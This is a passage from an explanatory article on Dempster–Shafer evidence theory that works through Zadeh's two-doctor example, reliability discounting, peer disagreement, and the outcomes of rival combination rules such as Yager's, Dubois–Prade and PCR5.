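Unlike Betty, real doctors do not know the true answer, which looks like a serious gap in the analogy. Shafer answers that the chances of the codes correspond to how often similar evidence should have been interpreted in each way in the past. The codes must then account for a doctor's fallibility. If such evidence is sometimes worthless, one code must give the message the meaning "any of the three", which puts mass on Θ. The first doctor's report puts no mass on Θ. That would be justified only if evidence like this doctor's had never been worthless and had never come from a patient with meningitis, and few medical findings could have such a record. A defender of the rule can therefore agree that the example gives an unrealistic answer, but attribute it to the doctor's report.

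Shafer adds a condition about how the messages arise, because discarding the impossible pairs is a form of conditioning, and conditioning misleads when someone chooses in a biased way what to reveal. In his example, one of three prisoners, Art, Bob and Carl, will be executed, and Art thinks each is equally likely to be the one. Art persuades a guard, who may not reveal Art's fate, to name one prisoner who will be released, and the guard names Carl. Simply conditioning on Carl's release raises Art's chance of execution from one third to one half, although the guard could have named somebody whatever Art's fate. If the guard picks at random between Bob and Carl when Art is the one condemned, Art's chance is still one third and Bob's has risen to two thirds.

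A brain surgeon who never ruled out a tumour, whatever the findings, would be like the guard. This habit could distort the relative support for a tumour and a concussion, but if the surgeon correctly ruled out meningitis, that conclusion would still hold. Shafer treats the absence of this kind of bias as part of independence, which the two-doctor example assumes.

Shafer also writes that Dempster's rule is not appropriate if, in more than one of the reports, chance determines the answer itself, as when a doctor means that 60 per cent of patients like this one have a tumour. His reason is that chance cannot determine the same answer twice. If we take both doctors to be quoting disease frequencies, Shafer's view therefore supports rejecting the calculation.

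A later defence of Dempster's rule interprets degrees of belief through bets instead of messages. Cuzzolin (2024), in *Reasoning with random sets*, reports that Dubucs and Shafer distinguish two readings of a degree of belief: an offer to bet at the corresponding odds, or a judgment that no strategy for exploiting such offers will multiply the money it risks by a large factor. They argue that only the second reading suits belief functions, and that it justifies Dempster's rule. It also makes the first doctor's zero plausibility for meningitis a very strong claim. At zero plausibility, a bet on meningitis costs nothing and pays out if the patient has it, so the gain relative to the stake has no limit. Accepting the report under this reading therefore means judging that the patient does not have meningitis.

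Xu and colleagues' defence of the two-doctor result assumes fully reliable evidence, but they concede more than their conclusion suggests. They accept that the critics' observation is correct and describe the assumption of full reliability as a limitation of both Dempster's rule and Bayes' rule. Replies to Zadeh have a similar structure. Haenni blamed the modelling, and the R Project tutorial on Zadeh's example remodels the case as a small network of beliefs. Dempster's rule then gives a result that the tutorial's author considers realistic.

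Tchamova and Dezert list equal reliability among the assumptions of the theory, but two sources can be equally unreliable. Equal reliability means only that the doctors have the same chance of being right, whereas Dempster's rule requires that chance to be 1. Most of the disagreement arises because the critics imagine two equally fallible doctors, while the rule applies to doctors whose evidence, correctly decoded, cannot be wrong.

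Both doctors can be fully reliable and still produce these reports. The prior chance that their messages are compatible is 0.2, which is not especially low. With ten colleagues like the second doctor, the chance is about one in ten million. Anyone who received such reports would have better reason to drop the assumption of full reliability than to accept the diagnosis. Dempster's rule has no step for dropping the assumption, so the user must decide whether to do so.

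### The contradiction theorem

Tchamova and Dezert's theorem goes further than calling the assumption unrealistic. Its proof that the theory contradicts itself runs as follows:

1. The frame lists every possible answer, and exactly one is true. The sources are independent, equally reliable and possibly informative, and their conflict K can take any value below 1.
2. If a source gives an answer zero plausibility, no later combination can raise it. The source cannot be revised on that point, so the theory must be granting it access to the absolute truth.
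3. Now let one doctor put all the mass on A and {A, B}, and another put all of it on C. Each excludes everything the other accepts, and Dempster's rule gives 0/0.
4. The rule's failure here supports the view that there is only one absolute truth. Otherwise it could have handled the case.
5. By step 2, each source has its own absolute truth. By step 4, there is only one. The theory therefore contradicts itself.

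Step 3 uses a case where K = 1, but step 1 restricts K to values below 1 so that the rule is defined. The clash appears only outside the theory's stated conditions, so it is not a contradiction within the theory.

Step 2 has a more basic problem, because zero plausibility supports only the conditional statement that if the first doctor is reliable, the patient does not have meningitis. When two such statements conflict, at least one doctor is unreliable, and there is no separate truth for each doctor. Step 4 is also unnecessary, because the frame is already defined so that exactly one answer is true.

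The 0/0 also arises in ordinary probability theory. Shafer normalises by conditioning on the event that the message makes sense, which means dividing by the probability of that event. When two reports conflict totally, that probability is zero, and ordinary conditional probability is also undefined for events of probability zero. Suppose a scan has reduced the probability of meningitis to exactly zero, and then a test that is positive only in patients with meningitis comes back positive. Bayes' rule also gives 0/0. By the reasoning of the theorem, probability theory would be contradictory too, because updating can never raise a probability of zero and the result is undefined when two zeros conflict. The usual conclusion is that the scan did not justify a zero or that the test can be positive in patients without meningitis.

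A small change to the totally conflicting reports shows why no single answer would do. If the first doctor leaves a tiny mass ε on Θ and the second a tiny mass δ, then as both shrink towards zero, the combined mass on meningitis approaches ε/(ε + δ). This can be anything from 0 to 1, depending on the ratio of ε to δ, and that ratio can't be determined from reports in which both exclusions are absolute.

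Tchamova and Dezert consider it an advantage of PCR5 that it returns an answer in this case, which can be useful in practice. But the two doctors cannot both be right, so using any rule that returns an answer means dropping the assumption that they are.

### Disagreement between peers

Philosophers also debate how equally trustworthy people should respond when they disagree. On the *equal-weight view*, associated with Adam Elga and David Christensen, one should give the judgement of an epistemic peer (roughly, someone as well placed to judge the question) exactly as much weight as one's own. Opponents such as Thomas Kelly defend "steadfast" responses, arguing that it can be reasonable to keep one's original opinion.

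Many philosophers equate the equal-weight view with splitting the difference. For the doctors, that would mean averaging the single-answer probabilities from the Bayesian calculation, 0 and 0.692, which gives meningitis a probability of about 0.35. This is close to what the critics seem to expect from equal reliability.

Easwaran and colleagues argue that averaging is a poor way to give equally reliable sources equal weight. If someone with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.3 meets a peer at 0.5 and then another at 0.8, averaging each time gives 0.6. Meeting them in the opposite order gives 0.525, and averaging all three at once gives 0.533. Averaging also cannot treat agreement as evidence. In an example of Christensen's, a doctor is 0.97 confident in a drug dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 0.96 confident in the same dose. Averaging would lower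 the first doctor's confidence when it should rise. Christensen holds that raising it is consistent with giving the colleague equal weight.

For Easwaran and colleagues, the core of the equal-weight view is anonymity: the outcome may depend on the opinions, but not on who holds which. Averaging satisfies this, and so does the rule they propose, *Upco* (short for "updating on the credences of others"). For a yes-or-no question on which two peers have credences p and q, both should move to

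$$\frac{pq}{pq+(1-p)(1-q)}.$$

With more possible answers, one multiplies the peers' credences for each answer and rescales. That is also what Dempster's rule does when both reports put all their mass on single answers. Pettigrew and Weisberg (2025), in *Jeffrey Pooling*, compare the two methods for credences of 0.4 and 0.8, and other pairs show how far they can differ:

| One peer | Other peer | Average | Upco |
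|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.999 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | undefined |

Under Upco, peers given equal weight can move by different amounts. When peers at 0.4 and 0.9 meet, the first moves almost to 0.9, because 0.9 is much further from an even split and so counts as stronger evidence. A peer at 0.5 changes nothing, since Upco treats that opinion as equally likely whether the proposition is true or false. With k possible answers, the neutral opinion is 1/k for each. The second doctor is far from neutral about the three diseases but is neutral between a tumour and a concussion, the only two the first doctor leaves open. The last two rows of the table correspond to the permanent exclusion and to total conflict.

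Averaging and Upco also serve different purposes. Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Updating on the evidence of others*, cite a result by Franz Dietrich that, for opinions about objective chance, Upco in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. This is one way to understand the "pooling of evidence" that Dezert and colleagues found obscure in Shafer. Averaging finds a compromise between opinions, which may be what a committee wants, but two people with separate evidence for the same conclusion should end up more confident than either was alone.

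Some philosophers insist on compromise. In *Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, Elkin and Wheeler defend a Reasonable Range Principle, that the resolution of a disagreement should not fall outside the range of views the peers expressed. Christensen's doctors break this principle if they become more confident than either was before. So does Zadeh's example, where a tumour that both doctors thought unlikely becomes certain. The two-doctor result does not break it, because that result is the first doctor's own view, which lies at one end of the range. Rejecting this result would mean requiring the outcome to fall strictly between the two opinions, and the example of the two witnesses to the red car shows that this requirement is too strong in general.

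The intuition that the second doctor should influence the result may come from cases where both doctors have the same evidence, which philosophers who write about disagreement usually assume of peers. If two doctors study the same scan and one rules out meningitis while the other thinks it very likely, at least one of them has misjudged the scan, and a compromise is reasonable if we don't know which. In the two-doctor example, the doctors have separate evidence, so they can differ without either having made a mistake. Easwaran and colleagues also use "peer" for responsible people whose evidence probably differs. Mulligan, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, argues that one should not choose between conciliatory and steadfast responses in advance, because a thoroughly Bayesian treatment recommends each in the appropriate cases, though he finds the few earlier attempts of this kind uncompelling.

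Upco assumes that the first doctor's zero is final, so it does not settle whether it should be. Easwaran and colleagues offer Upco as a shortcut that matches full Bayesian updating when a peer's reports follow a particular pattern. In their simplest illustration, a peer rounds each credence to the nearest tenth. If the proposition is true, the chance of hearing 0.1 is 1/55, the chance of hearing 0.2 is 2/55, and so on up to 10/55 for 1. The chance of hearing 0 is zero, so a report of 0 proves the proposition false.

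Real doctors who round their opinions do not fit this pattern. One who thinks meningitis has a 4 per cent chance would report 0, and some of those patients would have the disease. A Bayesian who knew how often that happened would use the true frequency instead of 0, so the report would no longer completely rule out meningitis. Such knowledge is scarce, and Cuzzolin attributes the continuing debate over combination rules to this problem, since the right choice seems to depend on facts about the sources' reliability and independence that users can hardly ever obtain.

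## What happens if each doctor may be wrong?

So far the calculations have taken both doctors' evidence to be incapable of misleading anyone. A user who doubts that can put the doubt into the reports before combining them. Shafer's method for this is *discounting*. Let α be the chance that a source is reliable. Discounting keeps the share α of every mass and moves the rest to the whole frame:

$$m^{\alpha}(X)=\alpha\,m(X)\ \text{ for } X\neq\Theta,\qquad m^{\alpha}(\Theta)=1-\alpha+\alpha\,m(\Theta)$$

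As with Shafer's witness Betty, an unreliable report provides no evidence, but its diagnosis may still be true. The mass removed from the report therefore goes to Θ and not to meningitis. *Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023) describes the result as a weighted sum of the original report and the vacuous one, which puts all its mass on Θ.

### Doubt about one doctor, then both

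Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the first doctor is unreliable. The masses of 0.6 on A and 0.4 on {A, B} become 0.54 and 0.36, and the remaining 0.10 goes to Θ. Combining these with the second doctor's unchanged report gives 0.108 for A, 0.082 for {A, B}, 0.08 for C and 0.01 for Θ. These sum to 0.28, and dividing each by this total gives the third row below.

| Chance of being unreliable | A | {A, B} | C | Θ |
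|---|---|---|---|---|
| None for either doctor | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| First doctor 1% | 0.571 | 0.386 | 0.038 | 0.005 |
| First doctor 10% | 0.386 | 0.293 | 0.286 | 0.036 |
| Second doctor 10% | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 |
| Both doctors 10% | 0.430 | 0.312 | 0.205 | 0.054 |

Doubting only the second doctor doesn't change the result, because it just shifts mass among {A, B}, C and Θ, and each of these sets contains either both A and B or neither.

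The other rows are easier to understand case by case. Pichon proves in *Equivalence of Correction and Fusion Schemes Under Meta-Independence of Sources* that, if the doubts about the sources are independent, discounting each report and then combining them without normalisation gives the same masses as working through every combination of reliable and unreliable sources. In the third row, the first doctor is reliable with chance 0.9, and the two reports are then compatible with chance 0.2, giving 0.18. The first doctor is unreliable with chance 0.1, and nothing then contradicts the second, giving 0.10. Normalisation divides both by their sum, 0.28, so the chance that the first doctor is unreliable rises from 10 to 36 per cent. The combined report therefore gives 64 per cent of the weight to the first doctor's report and 36 per cent to the second's.

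When both doctors may be wrong, the same reasoning lowers the reliability of each from 90 to 72 per cent. This equal loss of trust fits the critics' stipulation that the doctors are equally reliable, but it does not bring the two diagnoses close to a draw. Meningitis gets a mass of only 0.205, and changing the doctors' shared error rate would not raise it much. The mass on meningitis peaks at about 0.276, when that rate is near 31 per cent, and a tumour remains more plausible than meningitis at every rate below 100 per cent. This is because the second doctor left a tumour a plausibility of 0.2, while the first left meningitis none.

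### Further doctors who suspect meningitis

Discounting makes a much larger difference when there are more doctors. With 1 per cent doubt about the first doctor, and *n* independent colleagues who all give the second doctor's report, the plausibility of meningitis relative to that of a tumour is

$$\frac{\text{Pl}(C)}{\text{Pl}(A)}=0.01\times\frac{0.9^n}{0.2^n}=0.01\times 4.5^n.$$

| Doctors like the second | Pl(C) / Pl(A) | Mass on C | Chance that the first doctor is unreliable |
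|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.045 | 0.038 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.167 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.476 | 48% |
| 4 | 4.1 | 0.804 | 81% |
| 5 | 18.5 | 0.949 | 95% |

The ratio passes 1 at the fourth doctor. A smaller chance of error only delays this. If the chance is one in a thousand, the ratio passes 1 at the fifth doctor, and if it is one in a million, at the tenth. If there is no chance of error, the ratio stays at zero however many doctors there are. Each such opinion moved the odds by the same factor of 4.5 under Bayes' rule, so discounting does for belief functions what Cromwell's rule does for probabilities.

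This removes the hardest part of the example to accept, that a hundred colleagues could not outweigh one doctor. But it assumes that the colleagues' errors are independent. If all four relied on the same contaminated sample, they would all be wrong, and the fourth opinion would add almost nothing. Discounting each report separately cannot represent such a link between sources, but the scheme of Dubois and Denœux that Pichon builds on can.

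### Haenni's answer to Zadeh

Rolf Haenni, a computer scientist at the University of Berne, gave this kind of answer to Zadeh's example in a 2005 conference paper. He argued that the odd result came from how Zadeh had modelled the situation, not from Dempster's rule. In *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, he and the philosopher Stephan Hartmann also developed a general model of partly reliable sources within Dempster–Shafer theory.

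Smarandache and Dezert (2006), in *DSmT*, attribute two remedies to Haenni and reject both. The first allows a patient to have two of the three diseases at once. They reply that Zadeh's diseases were mutually exclusive, and that it is easy to find a case where the answers have to be, such as the remainder when a number is divided by three. They are right that this remedy solves a different problem.

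The second remedy discounts each doctor by 20 per cent. With the masses of 0.9 and 0.1 that Smarandache and Dezert use for Zadeh's example, this gives 0.39 each to meningitis and concussion, 0.10 to a tumour and 0.11 to Θ. They ask why the discount should be 20 per cent rather than 15 or 22, and where the figure comes from. The choice makes little difference here, since the tumour gets 0.11 at 15 per cent and 0.10 at 22 per cent, and the other two diseases get about 0.4 each in both cases.

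They also object that two sources can conflict without either being unreliable. One professor may call a student very good and another very bad, and both may be right if one is judging mathematics and the other English. But then the professors are answering different questions, and Shafer's requirement that the frame be fine enough already rules out combining their reports on a single scale.

Smarandache and Dezert put another case to Haenni at the 2005 conference. One source gives 0.99 to A, the other gives 0.99 to B, and each gives the remaining 0.01 to "C or D". Dempster's rule then makes "C or D" certain. Haenni replied that one source had excluded A and the other had excluded B, so all the mass should go to what remained. Smarandache and Dezert complain that he could have defended Zadeh's tumour in the same way, which is true, since both results follow from what the sources excluded.

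A tutorial for *dst*, a package for the statistics language R, remodels the 0.99 and 0.01 version of Zadeh's case without any discount rate. The first doctor never considers concussion and the second never considers meningitis, so each gets a separate list of two diseases. A third variable, the patient's actual disease, is tied to these by a logical "or", meaning that it must match at least one of the two diagnoses. Dempster's rule then puts 0.9801 on "meningitis or concussion", 0.0099 on each of the other two pairs, and 0.0001 on a tumour alone. Meningitis and concussion each have a plausibility of 0.99, and a tumour has about 0.02. The odds of "meningitis or concussion" against a tumour are 50 to 1.

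These figures are sensible, but they result from the "or". The network requires only that at least one doctor be right, whereas Zadeh's version required both to be. Its output equals that of the disjunctive rule, which assigns each product of masses to the union of the two sets instead of their intersection. With the standard numbers for the two doctors, the same assumption gives 0.48 to "tumour or meningitis", 0.10 to "tumour or concussion" and 0.42 to Θ. No single disease receives any belief, so the patient still has no diagnosis, although neither doctor has been overruled.

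### Where the figure comes from

Discounting needs a reliability for each source, which is often unknown. This matters much more in the two-doctor example than in Haenni's, because raising the doubt about the first doctor from 1 to 10 per cent multiplies the mass on meningitis by more than seven.

Cohen (2013), in *A Framework for Non-Monotonic Reasoning About Probabilistic Assumptions*, shows how sensitive the answer can be to the discount rates. Two analysts try to identify an object, one from photographs and the other from independent human intelligence. The first gives 0.99 to a field, the second gives 0.99 to a building, and both give 0.01 to a forest. Combining their reports without discounting makes the forest certain. Discounting the first analyst by 1 per cent and the second by 2 per cent gives the field 0.656, the building 0.325 and the forest 0.013. With rates of 29 and 30 per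 cent, the field and the building are nearly level, at about 0.42 and 0.40. Cohen finds it disturbing that such small differences in the rates matter so much.

When two reports conflict almost completely, at least one source is almost certainly unreliable, and a source with a 2 per cent chance of being unreliable is about twice as likely to be at fault as one with a 1 per cent chance. So the split of belief between the two reports depends on the ratio of these rates and hardly at all on their size. Cohen's worry still matters in practice, because nobody knows a human expert's reliability well enough to tell 1 per cent from 2.

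Cohen also reports Shafer's position that users must judge reliability as if they had not yet seen the reports, and objects that people naturally revise their trust in a source after hearing what it says. But normalisation already revises that trust. It raised the first doctor's chance of being unreliable from 10 to 36 per cent after one conflicting opinion. A user who also raised the starting rate because of the conflict would count the conflict twice. The critics agree with Shafer here. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* accepts discounting when there is prior information about reliability, but objects to using it as an "ad-hoc mechanism" to fix a bad result afterwards.

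Cohen's own proposal, the Non-Monotonic Probabilist, treats reliability as a provisional assumption and reconsiders it before combining the evidence if the conflict is serious enough. The system measures conflict over a set as twice the smaller of the belief in the set and the belief in its complement. When the two doctors' reports are combined without discounting, this measure is zero, because "tumour or concussion" has belief 1 and meningitis has 0. With 10 per cent doubt about the first doctor, it is 0.57. The measure therefore detects the disagreement only if someone has already allowed for error or has looked at the evidence before normalisation.

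Users can estimate a source's reliability from its track record, if it has one. *Evidence combination for a large number of sources* (2017) suggests using confusion matrices, which tabulate what a source reported against what turned out to be true. A hospital with enough follow-up data could build one for each doctor and see whether the doctor makes more errors on particular diseases. *Contextual* discounting can account for such differences by assigning a separate reliability for each possible true answer. Suppose the first doctor is fully reliable except with meningitis patients, where the reliability is 0.9. Then a tenth of each of the first doctor's masses moves to the same set with meningitis added. The combination gives meningitis 0.286, as before, but a tumour now gets 0.407 instead of 0.386, because the discounting no longer weakens the evidence that separates a tumour from a concussion.

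Other systems learn the rates from data along with everything else. In *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, a small network sets the reliability of each source except the first, using that source's evidence, the average evidence of all the sources and the difference between the two. The first source's reliability is fixed at 1 to give the others a point of reference. If that source ruled out an answer completely, it would be in the same position as the first doctor.

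*Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* (2017) deals with the common case where nobody can learn the reliabilities. It estimates each source's reliability from how much that source conflicts with the others. Two doctors conflict with each other to the same degree, so a symmetric measure discounts them equally, and meningitis cannot get above 0.276. If ten doctors agreed on meningitis, the first doctor would be the outlier and lose the most trust. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it has the double-counting problem and penalises a lone doctor who happens to be right.

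### Stating what one assumes about the sources

A user may believe more about a source than a reliability figure can express. Dubois and Denœux split reliability into relevance (the source is competent on the question) and truthfulness (it reports what it knows). The user ignores an irrelevant source, and believes the opposite of what a relevant but untruthful source reports. In *A consistency-specificity trade-off to select source behavior in information fusion*, Pichon, Destercke and Burger point out that this distinction shows what each combination rule assumes. Dempster's rule assumes that every source is relevant and truthful, while the disjunctive rule assumes that at least one is relevant.

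Pichon's paper on equivalence adds another kind of behaviour, which fits the critics' own description of the doctors. *Infinite classes* suggests that Zadeh's doctors may know about different diseases. In Pichon's scheme, a source with such a limited view of the possible answers says nothing about those outside it, so the user adds them to every set in its report. If the first doctor never considered meningitis, the 0.6 belongs on {A, C} and the 0.4 on Θ. Combining that with the second doctor's report produces no conflict. Meningitis gets 0.80, a tumour 0.06, and the remaining 0.14 is spread over larger sets. The doctors report the same masses as in the original example, but the diagnosis is reversed because the first doctor's zero for meningitis now means only that the doctor never considered it.

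A user with little or no experience of the sources still has to choose among such assumptions. Pichon and his co-authors propose two criteria, which can conflict. The result should be consistent, as measured by the highest plausibility that any single answer reaches before normalisation, and it should be as specific as possible. In one of their examples, a source spreads its mass over sets of five ordered values, and the highest plausibility is 0.4 if one accepts the report unchanged. Widening each set by one neighbour on either side raises it to 1. Ignoring the source also raises it to 1 but discards everything the source reported, so widening the sets is the better choice.

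For the two doctors, assuming that both are reliable gives a consistency of only 0.2, which is a clear warning. Assuming that at least one is reliable gives 1, but the result is vague. Assuming that the first doctor had a limited view gives 0.9 and a fairly definite diagnosis of meningitis. But assuming that only the first doctor is relevant also gives 1, and returns the first doctor's report. The criteria are good at revealing a problem with the standard assumption, but they don't establish which doctor to believe. Pichon and colleagues apply their method to a nuclear safety problem where explaining the choice matters as much as the result.

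### Readings that arrive over time

The first doctor's zero is an extreme case of a problem that engineers meet when a system keeps combining new sensor readings with its previous result. In *Pitfalls for recursive iteration in set based fusion*, Powell, Roberts and Marshall simulate a forecast with two possible answers, snow and rain. For 25 readings the input is 0.9 for snow and 0.1 for rain, and then the figures swap. With Dempster's rule, the system needs about another 25 readings before it responds to the change. Without normalisation it does worse, because mass builds up on the empty set until almost none is left for either answer. Even if the input stays at 0.55 for snow and 0.45 for rain, repeatedly applying Dempster's rule raises the result for snow above 99 per cent at the 23rd reading.

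Whether this is a defect depends on the readings. Each one multiplies the odds of snow by 9, or divides them by 9 after the swap, so 25 readings in one direction take 25 in the other to cancel. That is correct for independent evidence about a single fixed fact, and Bayes' rule gives the same result. But a sensor that looks at the same scene again adds little new evidence, and the scene may change. Powell and colleagues blame poor modelling as much as the theory. The system in their example eventually recovers, whereas the first doctor's report has the same effect as an endless run of readings against meningitis.

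In an example from Smarandache and Dezert, the first source puts 0.4 on A and 0.6 on C, the second 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B, and the third 0.8 on B and 0.2 on C. Combining the first two makes A certain, but the third excludes A, so Dempster's rule returns 0/0 whatever a fourth source reports. Smarandache and Dezert regard discounting as an ad hoc fix, but it works here. With 10 per cent doubt about each source, the three together give 0.41 to A, 0.37 to B and 0.21 to C, and a fourth source can change those values.

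Powell and colleagues describe a remedy, *convergence protection*, that acts on the running result instead of the reports. It caps the mass on any single answer and moves the excess to the whole frame. The system then adapts quickly, but it can lose the information from past readings. With a cap of 0.95, for instance, two reversed readings are enough to overturn the previous 25. If those two were noise, the system has discarded a good forecast.

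## What do other combination rules give?

Discounting changes the doctors' reports before Dempster's rule is applied, but the rule's critics usually keep the reports and change how the conflict is handled. With the standard numbers, multiplying the masses gives 0.12 to A and 0.08 to {A, B}. The remaining 0.8 is the conflict, which comes from pairs of sets with no answer in common.

Lefevre, Colot and Vannoorenberghe (2002), in *Reply to the Comments of R. Haenni*, write a whole family of rules as one formula. If m∩(X) is the mass that reaches X before normalisation, then

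$$m(X)=m_\cap(X)+w(X)\,K,\qquad \sum_X w(X)=1.$$

Rules in the family differ only in the weights w, which determine how much of the conflict each set receives. Dempster's rule belongs to the family because normalising amounts to giving 0.6 of the conflict to A and 0.4 to {A, B}. These shares are in proportion to the mass the sets already hold, so C gets none. Since the weights can be chosen freely, Smarandache and Dezert conclude in *A Simple Proportional Conflict Redistribution Rule* that there are infinitely many possible rules.

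### Where each rule sends the conflict

Smets leaves the conflicting mass on the empty set and reads it as a sign that the true answer may be missing from the frame. For this patient, that would mean strongly suspecting a fourth disease that neither doctor suggested.

Ronald Yager's rule moves the conflict to Θ. He reasons that a result is unreliable where the sources contradict each other, so the conflict should count as ignorance.

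Didier Dubois and Henri Prade assume that both sources are right when their sets overlap and that one of them is right when the sets do not. Their rule therefore assigns each conflicting product to the union of its two sets. The 0.48 from A and C goes to {A, C}, and the 0.32 from {A, B} and C goes to Θ.

The proportional conflict redistribution (PCR) rules come from Dezert–Smarandache theory and redistribute the conflict among sets that the doctors named. PCR1, the simplest, divides the total conflict in proportion to each set's average mass in the two reports. PCR5, which Tchamova and Dezert recommend, divides each conflicting product separately.

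Two more rules do not fit the formula. The disjunctive rule assigns each product of masses to the union of the two sets, whether or not they conflict, and plain averaging does not multiply masses.

| Rule | A | {A, B} | {A, C} | C | Θ | Empty set | Bet on A | Bet on C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Smets | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.80 | 0 |
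| Yager | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Dubois–Prade | 0.120 | 0.080 | 0.480 | 0 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Disjunctive | 0 | 0.100 | 0.480 | 0 | 0.420 | 0 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Average | 0.300 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.050 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| PCR1 | 0.360 | 0.280 | 0 | 0.320 | 0.040 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| PCR5 | 0.326 | 0.187 | 0 | 0.488 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

The last two columns use Smets's *pignistic* probabilities (from the Latin for a wager), which he proposed for making decisions. Calculating them means removing any mass on the empty set, rescaling the rest, and then dividing the mass on each set equally among its answers. The rescaling is normalisation again, so under Smets's rule the second doctor's opinion disappears when somebody has to choose a treatment.

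Every other rival rule gives meningitis some chance, but a tumour remains the leading diagnosis under all of them except PCR5. *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions* lists three quantities a user might maximise: belief, plausibility and pignistic probability. With PCR5, the diagnosis depends on which one the user picks, because meningitis has a higher belief (0.488 against 0.326) and pignistic probability, but a tumour has a slightly higher plausibility (0.512 against 0.488).

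Yager's rule reflects the disagreement between the sources, but its answer is vague. It assigns no mass to meningitis specifically, although 0.8 of the mass no longer excludes it. *Neural Networks with Differentiable Belief-Function Layers*, a recent paper, adopts the rule because training adjusts a network according to how strongly its output reacts to small changes. Under Dempster's rule this reaction grows as 1/(1 − K), from 1.33 at a conflict of K = 0.25 to about 5,000 at K = 0.9998, while under Yager's it stays at 1.

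The same paper points out that the mass Yager's rule puts on Θ can be separated into the mass that neither source committed to anything and the mass that they committed to incompatible answers. For the two doctors the first part is zero, so all of the 0.8 comes from disagreement.

### PCR5 step by step

Tchamova and Dezert apply PCR5 to their own example. With the standard numbers the calculation has four steps:

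1. Multiply the masses as in Dempster's rule. A has 0.12 and {A, B} has 0.08. There are two conflicting products, 0.48 from A against C and 0.32 from {A, B} against C.
2. Divide the 0.48 between A and C in the ratio of the masses that produced it, 0.6 to 0.8. A receives 0.206 and C receives 0.274.
3. Divide the 0.32 between {A, B} and C in the ratio 0.4 to 0.8. {A, B} receives 0.107 and C receives 0.213.
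4. Add everything up. A has 0.326, {A, B} has 0.187 and C has 0.488.

Steps 2 and 3 use the same division. When a mass p conflicts with a mass q, the set that held p gets back

$$s(p,q)=pq\cdot\frac{p}{p+q},$$

so for any non-empty set X the combined mass is

$$m_\cap(X)+\sum_{Y:\,X\cap Y=\emptyset}\Big(s\big(m_1(X),m_2(Y)\big)+s\big(m_2(X),m_1(Y)\big)\Big),$$

where s counts as zero if p and q are both zero. For A, the only disjoint set with mass in the second report is C, and s(0.6, 0.8) = 0.6² × 0.8 / 1.4 = 0.206.

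PCR5's result varies sensibly with the strength of the second opinion. If the second doctor only mildly suspects meningitis (C), assigning 0.5 to {A, B}, 0.1 to C and 0.4 to Θ, the result is 0.591 on A, 0.392 on {A, B} and 0.017 on C. If that doctor assigns all the mass to C, PCR5 gives 0.225 to A, 0.114 to {A, B} and 0.661 to C, while Dempster's rule is undefined.

When b1 and b2 sum to 1, there is no conflict to redistribute, and PCR5 returns the first doctor's report exactly. So does every rule in the table except averaging and the disjunctive rule. Tchamova and Dezert are therefore not quite right that PCR5 works at any level of conflict and respects all their assumptions, including the one that every informative source should affect the result. Returning one report unchanged is hardly a failing here, as with the two witnesses to the red car.

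PCR5 has a more serious drawback when evidence really is conclusive. Suppose a laboratory test rules out meningitis without error, so its report puts all its mass on {A, B}. Combining that report with the second doctor's by PCR5 still leaves a mass of 0.356 on meningitis. Tchamova and Dezert count it as a virtue that later evidence can always revise a PCR5 result, but this also means that no report can exclude an answer for good, even when it should.

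The first doctor's report counts against meningitis as strongly as that test does. The only difference is that the report divides its mass between A and {A, B}, which adds an opinion about the other two diseases. Yet replacing the test with this report raises the mass on meningitis from 0.356 to 0.488. PCR5 resolves the conflict between each piece of the first report and the second doctor's undivided 0.8 separately, and the smaller pieces recover less of the conflicting mass. Adding detail about a tumour therefore weakens the case against meningitis, although the detail has nothing to do with meningitis and no reading of the doctors' evidence seems to justify the change.

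PCR5 also disagrees with Bayes' rule where Bayes' rule is uncontroversial. In the Covid-19 example from Xu and colleagues, Bayes' rule and Dempster's rule both give a one-third chance of infection after a positive test, while PCR5 gives 0.439. One third is correct, because among 1,000 people tested, 90 infected and 180 uninfected people would test positive.

Xu and colleagues say that, as far as they know, all the alternatives devised in response to Zadeh are non-probabilistic, except Bayes' rule, Dempster's rule and the Evidential Reasoning rule of Yang and Xu. The Evidential Reasoning rule gives each report a weight and reduces to Dempster's rule when every weight is 1, so with full weights it also returns the first doctor's report. Tchamova and Dezert would not object to PCR5 being called non-probabilistic, because they themselves present it as "a non-Bayesian reasoning approach", but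 this should concern a user who has frequencies to work with.

### Order, agreement and ignorance

If a third doctor, with separate evidence, gives the same report as the second, a hospital could combine the first two reports and then add the third, or combine the last two and then add the first. The order of grouping doesn't affect the result under Dempster's rule, but it does under most alternatives. The table's last column shows a simpler test, in which two independent doctors each assign 0.6 to a tumour and 0.4 to Θ.

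| Rule | Mass on C: doctors 1 and 2 first, then 3 | Mass on C: doctors 2 and 3 first, then 1 | Belief in a tumour when two doctors agree at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Yager | 0.64 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Dubois–Prade | 0.64 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Disjunctive | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| PCR1 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| PCR5 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

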